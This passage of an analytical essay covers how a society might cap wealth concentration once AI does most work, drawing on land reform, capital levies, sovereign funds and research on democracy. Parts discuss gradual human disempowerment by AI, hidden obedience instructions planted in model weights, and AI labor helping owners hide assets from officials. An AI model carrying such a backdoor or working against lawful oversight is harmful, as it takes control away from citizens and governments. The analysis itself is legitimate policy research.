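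A center-right government abolished Sweden's wage-earner funds after winning the 1991 election. Westerberg, in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, concludes that the parties did so for ideological reasons. Poor results are not a good explanation, since Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, judged that the funds had generally met their financial goals, and Westerberg found that they fell only slightly short. Furåker (2016) thinks Swedish politicians are unlikely to revive the idea in the foreseeable future.

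The slow pace made the original plan less disruptive but also easier to stop. Sweden held elections every three years at the time, so the plan would have had to survive seven to twelve elections in a row before the funds owned half of the companies. Japan transferred most of its rented land within about three years, under an authority that voters could not remove.

### Whether a government could take AI capital the same way

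The successful reforms involved assets that officials could find, owners could not move and other people could run. AI capital only partly fits this description. Its least familiar part is a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves.

| Asset | Can it leave? | Can officials find it? | Who could run it after a seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | No | Yes, plot by plot | The tenants already on it |
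| Oil field | No | Yes | Trained engineers or contractors |
| Data center | No, though the next one can go elsewhere | Yes, by its size and power use | Technicians with access to its software |
| Chips | Yes, by truck or plane | Yes, until they leave a known site | Anyone with a data center, unless the owner has locked them |
| Model weights | Yes, as a copy | Not reliably | Anyone with enough chips |
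| AI labor | Yes, if its weights and chips do | Only through the hardware | Whoever controls its instructions |

Data centers are the asset most like farmland, but they lose value much faster. A rice field still grows rice ten years after a seizure, whereas chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year are worth less than 3 percent of their original price by then. A government that seizes a data center therefore has to keep buying chips. This weakens the comparison with oil for a small country that hosts American-owned data centers, because the United States could respond to a seizure by stopping chip exports.

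Model weights are the asset least like land, because they can be copied and quickly moved abroad. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which an owner with a 10-gigabit connection could send abroad in under 15 minutes. Even if officials seize the weights before then, they get only a copy, and the owner may have others. Seizing the weights could end a monopoly by letting more people use the model, but it would not reliably take the model away from its owner.

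AI labor raises a problem that land reformers never had. Japanese tenants wanted the reform and held half the elected seats on the local commissions. They knew which landlord owned which field, and they kept farming the land after the sale. AI labor that faithfully obeys its principal would not help officials find the principal's assets, and it would not work for a new owner until someone transferred control. Until then, the old owner could use it to fight the seizure in court, hide assets or lock out the new managers.

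A government could avoid some of these problems by taking shares instead of machines, as Meidner proposed. Shares are easy to find in company registers, at least when the owner does not conceal them through foreign companies, and the business can continue as before. Whether the government can then run the company depends on whom its AI systems obey. If they obey the board, the new shareholders can elect a new board that controls the machines. If they obey the founder personally, the government may own a company that it cannot run. While it still has the power, a majority that wants to keep this option open could require large companies to make their AI systems obey the lawful board.

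The political conditions look less favorable. The owners of AI companies compete with one another, and some might welcome the seizure of a rival. But in Albertus's theory, reform requires a split between the owners and the government, and a government that relies on AI companies for its defense and growth is unlikely to want to break with them. No foreign army is likely to impose reform on the United States the way MacArthur did on Japan. In smaller countries, outside pressure would more likely protect the owners, as it did in Iran.

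Even if a seizure succeeded, assets such as data centers would be harder to divide among citizens than farmland. Japan's government passed the land on to millions of farm households, each of which could work its own plot. A data center can't be split up this way, so either the state would run it or citizens would hold claims on its income. Growiec and colleagues want to ban the sale of such claims, as Mexico banned ejido members from selling their land. The Mexican ban prevented new estates from forming but left farmers dependent on the officials who gave out land and credit. Automatic, equal payments to every citizen would give officials less to bargain with, although the government would still control the machines that earn the money.

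## One-time levies and early public stakes

A tax on existing wealth, such as a data center, cannot discourage the investment that created it, because the owner has already made that investment. This makes a surprise levy attractive to governments, but a government will have the same reason to impose another once owners have built more. Owners who expect another levy have less reason to invest.

### Why owners doubt a promise not to tax

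Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is *time-inconsistent* if a government gains by announcing it but will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. Stanley Fischer applied the idea to capital taxes in 1980, in a model where people save first and the government then sets taxes.

Suppose an owner can spend $100 million on a data center that will be worth $130 million next year, including its earnings, or on foreign bonds that will be worth $110 million. The government promises not to tax the data center, so the owner builds it. A year later the government breaks its promise and takes 30 percent. It collects $39 million, and the data center keeps running.

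If the owner had expected the levy to leave only $91 million from the data center, they would have bought the bonds instead, and the government would have collected nothing. A levy of 15 percent would have suited both sides better, because it would have raised $19.5 million and left the owner with $110.5 million, slightly more than the bonds would have paid. But a government that can take 15 percent of a finished data center can also take 30, so the owner has little reason to believe a promise to stop at 15.

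An owner who cares only about the average outcome will buy the bonds if the chance of a 30 percent levy is above about 51 percent. The damage from a first levy therefore depends on how much it raises owners' estimate of the chance of a second. Michael Keen (2013), an economist then at the International Monetary Fund, warned that such a levy could make owners distrust all tax policy. A government that surprised them once might next cancel the deductions they were counting on for past investments.

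In theory a levy can avoid this harm even if it might be repeated. Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argued that investment need not fall if the government uses levies only in emergencies that owners can anticipate, that anyone can verify and that the government does not control. A major war comes close to meeting these conditions. Full automation meets them less well, because nobody could say exactly when it had happened and governments can speed it up or slow it down.

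A majority that wants a cap also has a reason to repeat the levy. After a 50 percent levy, a reinvestor that paid no other tax would take about 20 years in the slow economy, and about 7 in the fast one, to regain its old share of total wealth. The majority would probably impose another levy by then, so owners would have reason to expect one.

### Levies after the two world wars

After the First World War, several European governments tried to pay their debts with capital levies. Eichengreen found that in a democracy, owners' resistance was certain to delay a levy. The delay gave owners time to move their capital abroad, and the emergency that had justified the levy eased.

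*One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021) reports that the levies in Germany and Austria set off substantial capital flight. In Hungary, large landowners and small farmers allied against the levy, and the government soon repealed it. Czechoslovakia raised about half of what it expected. *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026) notes that Eichengreen still judged the Czechoslovak levy marginally successful, because the government acted quickly, controlled capital movements and reserved the money for the costs of founding a new state. The levy also fell mainly on a small German minority, which may have made it easier to pass.

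Eichengreen concluded that levies succeed only in cases like Japan's after 1945, where a foreign occupier suppressed much of the democratic process. O'Donovan objects that Japan's was the only levy Eichengreen examined from after the Second World War. Several European levies of that period did much better than earlier ones, and a democratic parliament passed the largest, West Germany's, after years of open debate.

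The German law of 1952 charged households and companies 50 percent of what they had owned on June 21, 1948, the date of a currency reform. The rate represented an equal sharing of losses between people whose property had survived the war and those whose property had not. Owners could pay in quarterly installments until 1979. The money helped compensate refugees and people who had been bombed out, and paid for loans, pensions and social housing.

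Brassac puts the total owed at roughly 60 percent of West Germany's national income in 1952. The levy brought in an average of 2.2 percent of national income a year in the 1950s, 0.9 percent in the 1960s and 0.3 percent in the 1970s. France's levy of 1945 was much smaller, about 12 percent of one year's income. Prices there rose about 50 percent a year while people were paying, so the government received far less in real terms than taxpayers originally owed.

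Three things protected the German levy from capital flight. Parliament had set the valuation date four years in the past, so moving money during the debate did not reduce anyone's bill. Governments still restricted cross-border capital movements, and the long payment period kept annual payments low. A majority today could also use a past valuation date where the law allows it, though Proposition 42 now largely forbids this in California. Capital controls would be much harder to restore.

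Economists writing for VoxEU estimate that the levy alone lowered the richest 1 percent's share of German wealth by about 3 percentage points. *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick 2026) documents a fall in that share from close to 50 percent in 1895 to 26 percent. The levy's estimated effect is about an eighth of that fall.

The levy was weak as a cap mainly because it set each owner's debt as a fixed sum of money. A 50 percent levy paid over 30 years without interest comes to about 1.7 percent of the original fortune each year. In the slow economy, a reinvestor's fortune would double in a little over nine years, and the same payment would then equal about 0.8 percent of it. In the fast economy, the payment would equal about 0.01 percent of the fortune after five years.

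### Taxes paid in shares

A government can avoid this erosion by taking shares, which gain value as the company grows. After 1945, Belgium apparently required companies to pay its levy in shares, and France made this optional. According to Brassac, French companies paid a little more than half of their 15.4 billion francs in shares. The state created an investment company to hold them instead of selling them at once.

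Payment in shares also helps with private AI companies, which outsiders can hardly value, because a government that takes 5 percent of the shares gets 5 percent of the company whatever it is worth. Japan instead relied on owners' own valuations, and discouraged low ones by letting the government buy any asset at the declared price.

If the government took 10 percent of a reinvestor's shares just once, however, the reinvestor would regain its old fraction of total wealth in about three years in the slow economy and one year in the fast one. To cap that fraction, the government would have to take shares every year, as the original plan for Sweden's wage-earner funds would have done.

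### Funds that hold capital for everyone

A *sovereign wealth fund* is a pool of investments that a government owns. Norway's fund has received the state's oil and gas revenue since 1996. At the end of 2024 it was worth about 19.7 trillion kroner ($1.7 trillion), or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and it owned about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. In 1976 Alaska's voters created a smaller fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. It holds roughly $80 billion and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

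Neither fund took anything from the owners of the companies it invested in, because both bought shares at market prices. Buying early helps citizens only if the price is still low. If investors already expect AI to make a company enormously profitable, the fund has to pay a share price that reflects those expected profits.

Korinek and Lockwood still see such a fund as useful insurance. If AI development stalls, the shares earn modest returns, but people keep their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares pay off just as tax revenue from wages collapses. A country with few AI companies would need to buy foreign shares, as Norway does. Growiec and colleagues point out that without those shares, its citizens would be no better off than if autonomous machines kept the profits.

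Whether a fund keeps its share of a country's capital depends on how much it pays out. The fund in the table starts with 10 percent of all wealth and earns the same return as a reinvestor. That return is 7.5 percent in the slow economy, where total wealth grows at 4 percent, and 100 percent in the fast one, where total wealth grows at 90 percent.

| What the fund pays out each year | Its share after 20 years, slow economy | Its share after 5 years, fast economy |
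|---|---|---|
| All its returns | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 3.5% of its value (slow) or 10% (fast) | 10% | 10% |
| Nothing | 20% | 16% |

A fund that pays out everything it earns stays the same size while the economy grows. To keep its share of total wealth, it can pay out only the difference between its return and the growth rate of that wealth. The same difference is the tax rate that would stop a reinvesting owner's share from growing. If the fund earned 5 percent in the slow economy instead of 7.5, it could pay out only 1 percent. Under Norway's guideline, the government can spend about 3 percent of the country's sovereign wealth fund a year, which is the fund's expected return after inflation. That preserves the fund's purchasing power but not its share of a growing world economy.

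Even a public fund that maintains its share of the country's capital does not limit how the rest is divided among private owners. If the fund always held 30 percent, reinvestors together could never hold more than 70 percent, but one of them might eventually hold all of that.

Individual claims under universal basic capital have the same problem. People who spend all the returns on their claims end up with a smaller share of total capital as other owners reinvest. The claims would keep their share only if part of the return were automatically reinvested, and voters who needed the money might well object to that.

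A *windfall clause* is a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. Companies may agree to one early, when such profits still look unlikely. The promise covers only the companies that make it, and they may not keep it if they later have good reason to change it. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a similar limit, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent. In the fast economy an investor would have reached that cap in under five years. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company.

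### American stakes in 2025 and 2026

On February 3, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to plan a national sovereign wealth fund. The order created no fund and provided no money.

The government then began to take stakes in individual companies. On August 22, 2025, the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, paid for with federal grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. Intel said the government would be a passive owner with no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters.

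The Intel purchase slightly diluted existing shareholders and gives taxpayers part of any later gain, but it took nothing from the owners of the leading AI companies. A government could ask for shares whenever it gives an AI company grants, cheap power or public land, though the fastest-growing companies may be the ones that least need this help.

A tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 is closer to universal basic capital. It gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 a $1,000 account, and the money must go into funds that track an index of American companies. With about 3.6 million births a year, the government will deposit about $3.6 billion a year, or roughly 0.002 percent of American household wealth. Starting July 4, 2026, families could also add up to $5,000 a year, which will mostly help those who already have money to save.

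### Limits and bans in constitutions

A constitution can make a promise about taxes easier to believe. In the data center example, a constitutional cap of 15 percent would let the government collect $19.5 million, while a government free to take any amount would collect nothing. A majority that wants a cap could therefore gain by writing a predictable yearly tax into the constitution, even though it would give up the power to surprise owners.

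Constitutions can also limit property directly. Mexico's constitution limits each person to 100 hectares of irrigated farmland. A 1992 amendment let companies own up to 25 times as much, which made large holdings possible again, though the limit on individuals remained. Portugal's 1976 constitution declared that the nationalizations after the 1974 revolution were irreversible. In 1989, parliament removed the clause by a two-thirds majority, and the government later sold many of the companies.

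Owners can also use constitutional amendments to constrain later majorities. Texas voters amended their constitution in 2023 to ban taxes on individuals' net worth, so a later majority there would need another amendment, as in California under Proposition 42.

A national ban would be much harder to undo. Amending the U.S. Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block a change. The 13 least populous states have less than 5 percent of the population. A cap with the same protection would be just as hard for owners to remove. If either side entrenched its rule before full automation, the other would need that same level of support to undo it later, and owners will have more to spend on the fight once their fortunes have grown.

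### Whether the state would gain too much power

If the state owned most AI capital, its officials would control that capital as well as the laws. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private ownership protects dissent, because a government's opponents can find money and jobs outside the state. This argument is weaker if a few reinvestors own nearly everything, but replacing them with one ministry would not restore independent sources of money and jobs.

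Norway limits the danger by investing its fund only abroad and by holding no more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any one company. These rules work well for small stakes, but they would be less useful to a majority that wanted to influence what AI labor does, because a state that never votes against the managers leaves them in control.

Another answer is to let citizens own the shares themselves, which gives them more legal protection than a yearly payment from a public fund. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the ordinary budget.

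Individual ownership can fail too if people are free to sell. In 1992 Russia began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and some buyers used them to acquire large stakes. A ban on sales would prevent that, but millions of small shareholders would still struggle to supervise a company. Citizens could instead choose among competing funds that voted on their behalf. They could move their votes away from a fund they distrusted, and no single ministry would control all the shares.

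## Whether majorities keep their power when AI does the work

Citizens who hold shares in a public fund still need courts that recognize their claim and officials who pay it. Rich owners have so far had practical reasons to tolerate such arrangements, because they needed the majority's work, taxes and soldiers and feared its anger. Full automation would remove most of those reasons without changing anyone's legal right to vote.

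### Strikes and taxes

A strike works because owners lose output every day it lasts. In April 1893, Belgian workers held a general strike for the right to vote, and within a week parliament gave a vote to nearly every adult man, with extra votes for men who had property or education. Another general strike failed in 1902, and one in 1913 won only a commission to study the matter. Men did not get equal votes until after the First World War. Owners could often wait out a strike even when they needed workers, and if machines did the work, owners would lose nothing by waiting.

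Governments also depend on the majority for money. Personal income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that governments tended to become more democratic after they raised taxes relative to the services they provided. A heavy tax burden alone had no clear effect. Taxpayers apparently demand a say when they feel they get too little for their money. If a few owners of machines paid nearly all the taxes, the bargaining power that comes from paying them would pass to those owners.

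### Soldiers and top tax rates

The evidence is strongest for military service. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared how wider voting rights and mass mobilization for war affected inheritance taxes over two centuries. They found little evidence that wider voting rights raised these taxes and very strong evidence that mobilization did.

Their later book on income taxes reached a similar result, which Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, summarizes. In countries that mobilized for the First World War, the average top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. In countries that did not, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. Top rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. (Hemel notes that the book does not test the effect of women's suffrage.)

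Scheve and Stasavage explain the increase by a fairness argument. If the state conscripts poor men, people said, it should conscript wealth too. In the British parliament, arguments that a tax would make up for some other unfairness rose from under 6 percent of arguments about tax fairness before the war to 62 percent during it. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more. Railways could carry huge armies to the front, but weapons could not yet replace infantry, so governments needed millions of young men, most of them from families that were not rich.

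Robot soldiers would end this source of power if Hemel is right. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, a majority might find another fairness argument, for example that AI companies trained their systems on what everyone else had written. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain jointly over the use of their work, as they propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. That would give these groups some power while AI developers still needed new material from people, but full automation would probably end that need.

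Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mobilization raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* found that these taxes rose much less in countries where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments there worried about rebuilding.

Neither explanation accounts well for how long the high rates lasted. The top American rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam. A tax can evidently outlast the conditions that produced it, at least for a while.

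### Revolt and refusal

Fear of revolution may explain why elites shared the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a frightened elite can offer the public money today, but the public has no reason to believe the payments will continue once the danger has passed.

Suppose people can organize a revolt in about one year out of five, and a successful revolt would be worth 6 a year to them, or 60 over ten years. In a year when they can revolt, the elite offers them 10. They expect the same offer only in later years when they can revolt, so it averages 2 a year after this one and totals 28 over ten years, less than a revolt would bring. If the vote would bring them 7 a year, or 70 over ten years, they will accept it instead of revolting. The elite gives up more than it wanted to but avoids a revolt in which it would lose everything.

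In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested this theory on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They used revolutions in neighboring countries as a sign of how threatened each government felt, and found that voting reforms fit the theory's predictions. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But it also notes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

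In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote gives lasting power to people whose threat of revolt is temporary. That power lasts only if the elite can't easily take the vote back. One thing that has stopped elites from doing so is people's ability to revolt again, which automated police could permanently remove.

Governments also need officials and soldiers who will carry out orders. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared a nationalist official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. The regular army refused to defend the elected government. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp, the central bank refused to give him money, and unions called a general strike. He fled after four days. People's freedom to refuse orders had helped both the coup and the elected government.

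### What oil states suggest

Some governments, which political scientists call *rentier states*, already depend on income that few of their citizens produce, usually from oil. Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that exported more oil and minerals were less democratic. He suggested that such governments can tax lightly, spend generously and fund strong security forces, so citizens have less reason to demand a say and less chance of getting one. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise notes that mineral-rich economies tend to have low labor shares and poor records on democracy. Its main finding is that wages in twelve industrial countries could rise if labor's share of income fell. Workers might therefore grow richer for a time while losing political power.

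*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged the oil finding. A country can differ from its neighbors in many ways besides oil, and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy without it. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. Countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals, and many of the tests linked greater dependence to more democracy.

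Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took control of income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the income. A state that owned its country's AI capital would be in the same position as those governments.

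The evidence from oil states mainly concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic, so it is a weak guide to whether an established democracy would collapse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. But Norway still taxes wages and needs people to run its hospitals, police and army, so its experience cannot show what would happen in a state that did not need its people's work or taxes.

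The oil states Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens, so it is doubtful that most people there live in abject poverty, as *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use by the token, claims. In early 2011, while protesters were bringing down governments elsewhere in the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and other benefits, or nearly $5,000 for each resident. Saudis had little say in elections and paid little tax, but they could still get money from the state, probably because the king feared a revolt. The paper's example is weaker than its advice, which is that governments should pass AI taxes early, while they still have reasons to care what citizens need.

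### Why the supports could weaken together

In the past, one source of power could make up for the loss of another. Workers who could not strike might still be needed as soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken all of these sources of power at the same time, even if nobody plans it.

The argument begins with tax revenue. If AI systems produce most income, a government gains less from educating its people and keeping them productive. A government today also cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because they may refuse to act or turn against it. Replacing them with machines removes that risk, and machines can also watch people closely enough to stop a protest before it grows. Finally, AI systems may draft and interpret so much law that citizens can no longer follow or challenge it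 without help from other machines.

Governments have ordinary reasons to make each of these changes. Machines cost less than officials, take no bribes and do not form factions. A country that kept human soldiers might also lose a war to one that replaced them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution can make the problem worse because it moves the burden of protecting people onto the state. Consider a household that earns $40,000 in wages and pays $8,000 in tax. If it angers the government, it still has an employer, and the government loses the tax if the household stops working. After full automation, the same household might receive $40,000 from the government and pay no tax. Its after-tax income is higher, but the government can now save $40,000 by cutting it off.

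Kulveit and colleagues worry, in part, that institutions might come to serve no human at all. That is less likely if the machines are obedient, because somebody gives them instructions. Any power the majority lost would then go to officials, owners or both.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a related argument in 2021, which Trammell and Patel cite as a case against their own view. Democracy has been common for only about 200 of the roughly 5,000 years that states have existed, and Garfinkel thinks industrialization may have made it acceptable to elites. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because factories were harder to divide up than estates and the owners could threaten to build elsewhere. They also gained from public schools, because they needed educated workers, and they had more to lose from unrest in crowded cities.

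Automation would reverse much of this. Schools would no longer make owners richer, and strikes and draft resistance would become pointless. Voters who lived on public payments might also demand far more redistribution than voters with jobs, which would give owners a stronger motive to resist democracy. Garfinkel estimated about a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still exist. He admits that theories of why democracy spread are hard to confirm. A forecast for a thousand years from now is also little help in predicting the first few decades after full automation, when a majority would have to impose a cap.

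### The case that democracy would last

Retired people already have great political influence without working or fighting. The US Congress has largely protected their pensions for decades. Since 2011, Britain has normally raised its state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. Governments protect pensions mostly because older people vote. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25.

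Pensioners are an imperfect precedent for keeping political power without working, because workers have reasons to support them. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that canceled pensions would anger people whose work it still needs. If nobody worked, pensioners' allies would have no labor to withhold either.

Military service is a better test because its importance faded long ago. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 percent of the population. It ended the draft in 1973 and now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 percent. Union membership also fell, from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about a tenth. Americans kept their elections throughout, but the top income tax rate fell from 91 percent in the 1950s to 37 percent today. Other things changed too, and the government still needed workers and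 taxpayers, but the record suggests that a majority's power over the rich could weaken long before the majority lost its vote.

Keeping people comfortable would also become far cheaper. High taxes would no longer discourage necessary work, as Trammell and Patel note, and growth would shrink the share of output needed. In the fast economy, where output grows by 90 percent a year, it would be about 600 times larger after ten years. A government could then pay everyone today's average income with less than 0.2 percent of output. Owners might accept that bill to avoid a fight. They would have more reason to fight a cap, which would still take 10 percent of their fortunes every year.

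Obedient AI could strengthen the majority as well. Tax officials could use it to examine every company an owner controls, value private shares and trace transfers abroad. Voters could ask it how a bill would affect them and who paid for the campaign against it. Owners would have similar tools, but a government that collects a fifth of national income can rent more AI labor than any owner with a smaller income.

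### Whether people could rely on disruption

Trammell and Patel also argue that people can have power without being needed for production, if they are able to cause enough destruction. AI might spread this ability widely, for instance by helping more people to engineer dangerous viruses. It is illegal for an angry worker to demand $100,000 a year in return for not releasing one, but Trammell and Patel regard that as a political choice that a society could change. They hope for a milder version that would win people a say without letting them devastate the world. They compare arranging this kind of power on purpose to going to the gym, which people started doing when their jobs stopped giving them exercise.

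In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* group replied that a virus threatens humans much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that dangerous citizens would give such a state a reason to want fewer of them or to confine them. The commenter thinks the chance to revolt is shrinking, because automated police could spot dissent early and AI systems coordinate better than people do. The commenter adds that elections, human officials, human soldiers and the possibility of revolt would all lose force at roughly the same time as labor.

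The reply is convincing about viruses. But the threat of a virus is also a flawed support for majority rule, because one person can carry it out as easily as 60 million. That person could be an extremist or a reinvestor who wants to stop a tax, whereas strikes and mass protests are stronger when more people join. A majority also could not use a virus against owners without risking its own members' lives.

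The gym comparison holds up better if the law makes people necessary to government even where machines could do the work. A country could require a jury to approve any use of force against civilians, or require human officers to confirm an order before automated police act on it. Kulveit and colleagues would expect military rivals to push governments to drop such requirements because they cause delays. That pressure is strong for missile defense but much weaker for tax collection, where a week's wait does little harm.

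These safeguards would have to work in practice. Britain's monarch still has to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708, and voters could likewise end up approving decisions that others had made. But people noticed when British monarchs lost their power, because Parliament won it through a civil war and the overthrow of James II in 1688. Someone who wanted to reduce voters to the same role would need the means to defy them, which in an automated state would be the machines that enforce the law.

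### Whom the enforcing machines obey

Suppose a majority passes a 10 percent wealth tax and the largest owner refuses to pay. Machines are responsible for assessing the fortune, freezing the accounts and, if necessary, guarding the data center while officials take control of it. Because the machines are all perfectly obedient, whether the tax is enforced depends on whose instructions they follow.

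| Whom they obey | The owner refuses to pay | A president wants critics audited | How owners could gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law, as courts interpret it | They collect the tax once the courts uphold it | They refuse | By changing the law or influencing who becomes a judge |
| The officeholder | They collect it if the officeholder wishes | They comply | By winning over one person |
| The supplier | They collect it if the supplier allows it | They comply if the supplier allows it | By owning the supplier |

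In 1972, President Richard Nixon's staff gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax office, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in his safe. An AI system that obeyed the president would have audited the people on it, and could just as easily have spared the president's richest donors.

Supplier control is a risk even if every official is honest. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. Carvalho warns that AI companies could punish a country by cutting off its access. This danger would be most serious if the country's police and tax office ran on the companies' systems. The main shareholder of such a company might be the person who owed the tax. A government could protect itself by keeping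 a copy of the model's weights and running it in its own data centers, but it would still need replacement chips and would have to check that the model contained no hidden instruction to obey its maker.

Machines that obeyed the law could leave a majority stronger than it is today. Landlords often defeated land reform by persuading officials not to apply it, but such machines could not be bribed or swayed by friendship. They also would not have stood aside, as the German army did during the Kapp Putsch in 1920. But somebody has to decide what unclear laws mean and update the machines when the legislature changes the law, and whoever can do that alone controls the machines in practice. A country could require the courts, the legislature and the agency to approve each update, so that an owner would have to win over all three.

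A majority is better off deciding early who will command the machines. While people still staff the army and the tax office, they can refuse to hand over their work until the government settles the question. Once machines have replaced them, a majority could only ask whoever commands the machines to give up control.

### A poorer state and a state that owners control

Owners could hold nearly all of a country's capital without controlling its government. Suppose they receive 95 percent of national income before tax and the state takes a fifth of all income. The state would have fewer machines than the owners combined, but its revenue would grow with the economy, so it would not fall further behind.

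The British Parliament controlled the East India Company even though the company had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament supervised the company from 1784, ended its trading monopolies and transferred its territory to the Crown in 1858, after a great rebellion in India. The company needed its charter, British courts and the Royal Navy's protection, and its officers were British subjects who might not have fought their own government. A reinvestor's machines would have no such loyalty to the state. A state poorer than the owners it governs would therefore have to stop them from arming their machines at all, whereas Britain never had to stop the company from keeping an army.

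A captured democracy still holds elections, so elections alone would not distinguish it from a poorer state that is still democratic. A better sign is what happens when voters approve a measure that the largest owners oppose. This sign can also mislead, because voters may reject such measures themselves, as Californians did, and a government may hesitate to tax owners who can leave. The difference is clearest after a tax has passed and the courts have upheld it. In the poorer but democratic state, the tax office then collects the money, and a majority that chose not to cap fortunes this year can still do so ten years later. If the owners control the tax office's machines, the tax could raise nothing even if 90 percent of voters approved it.
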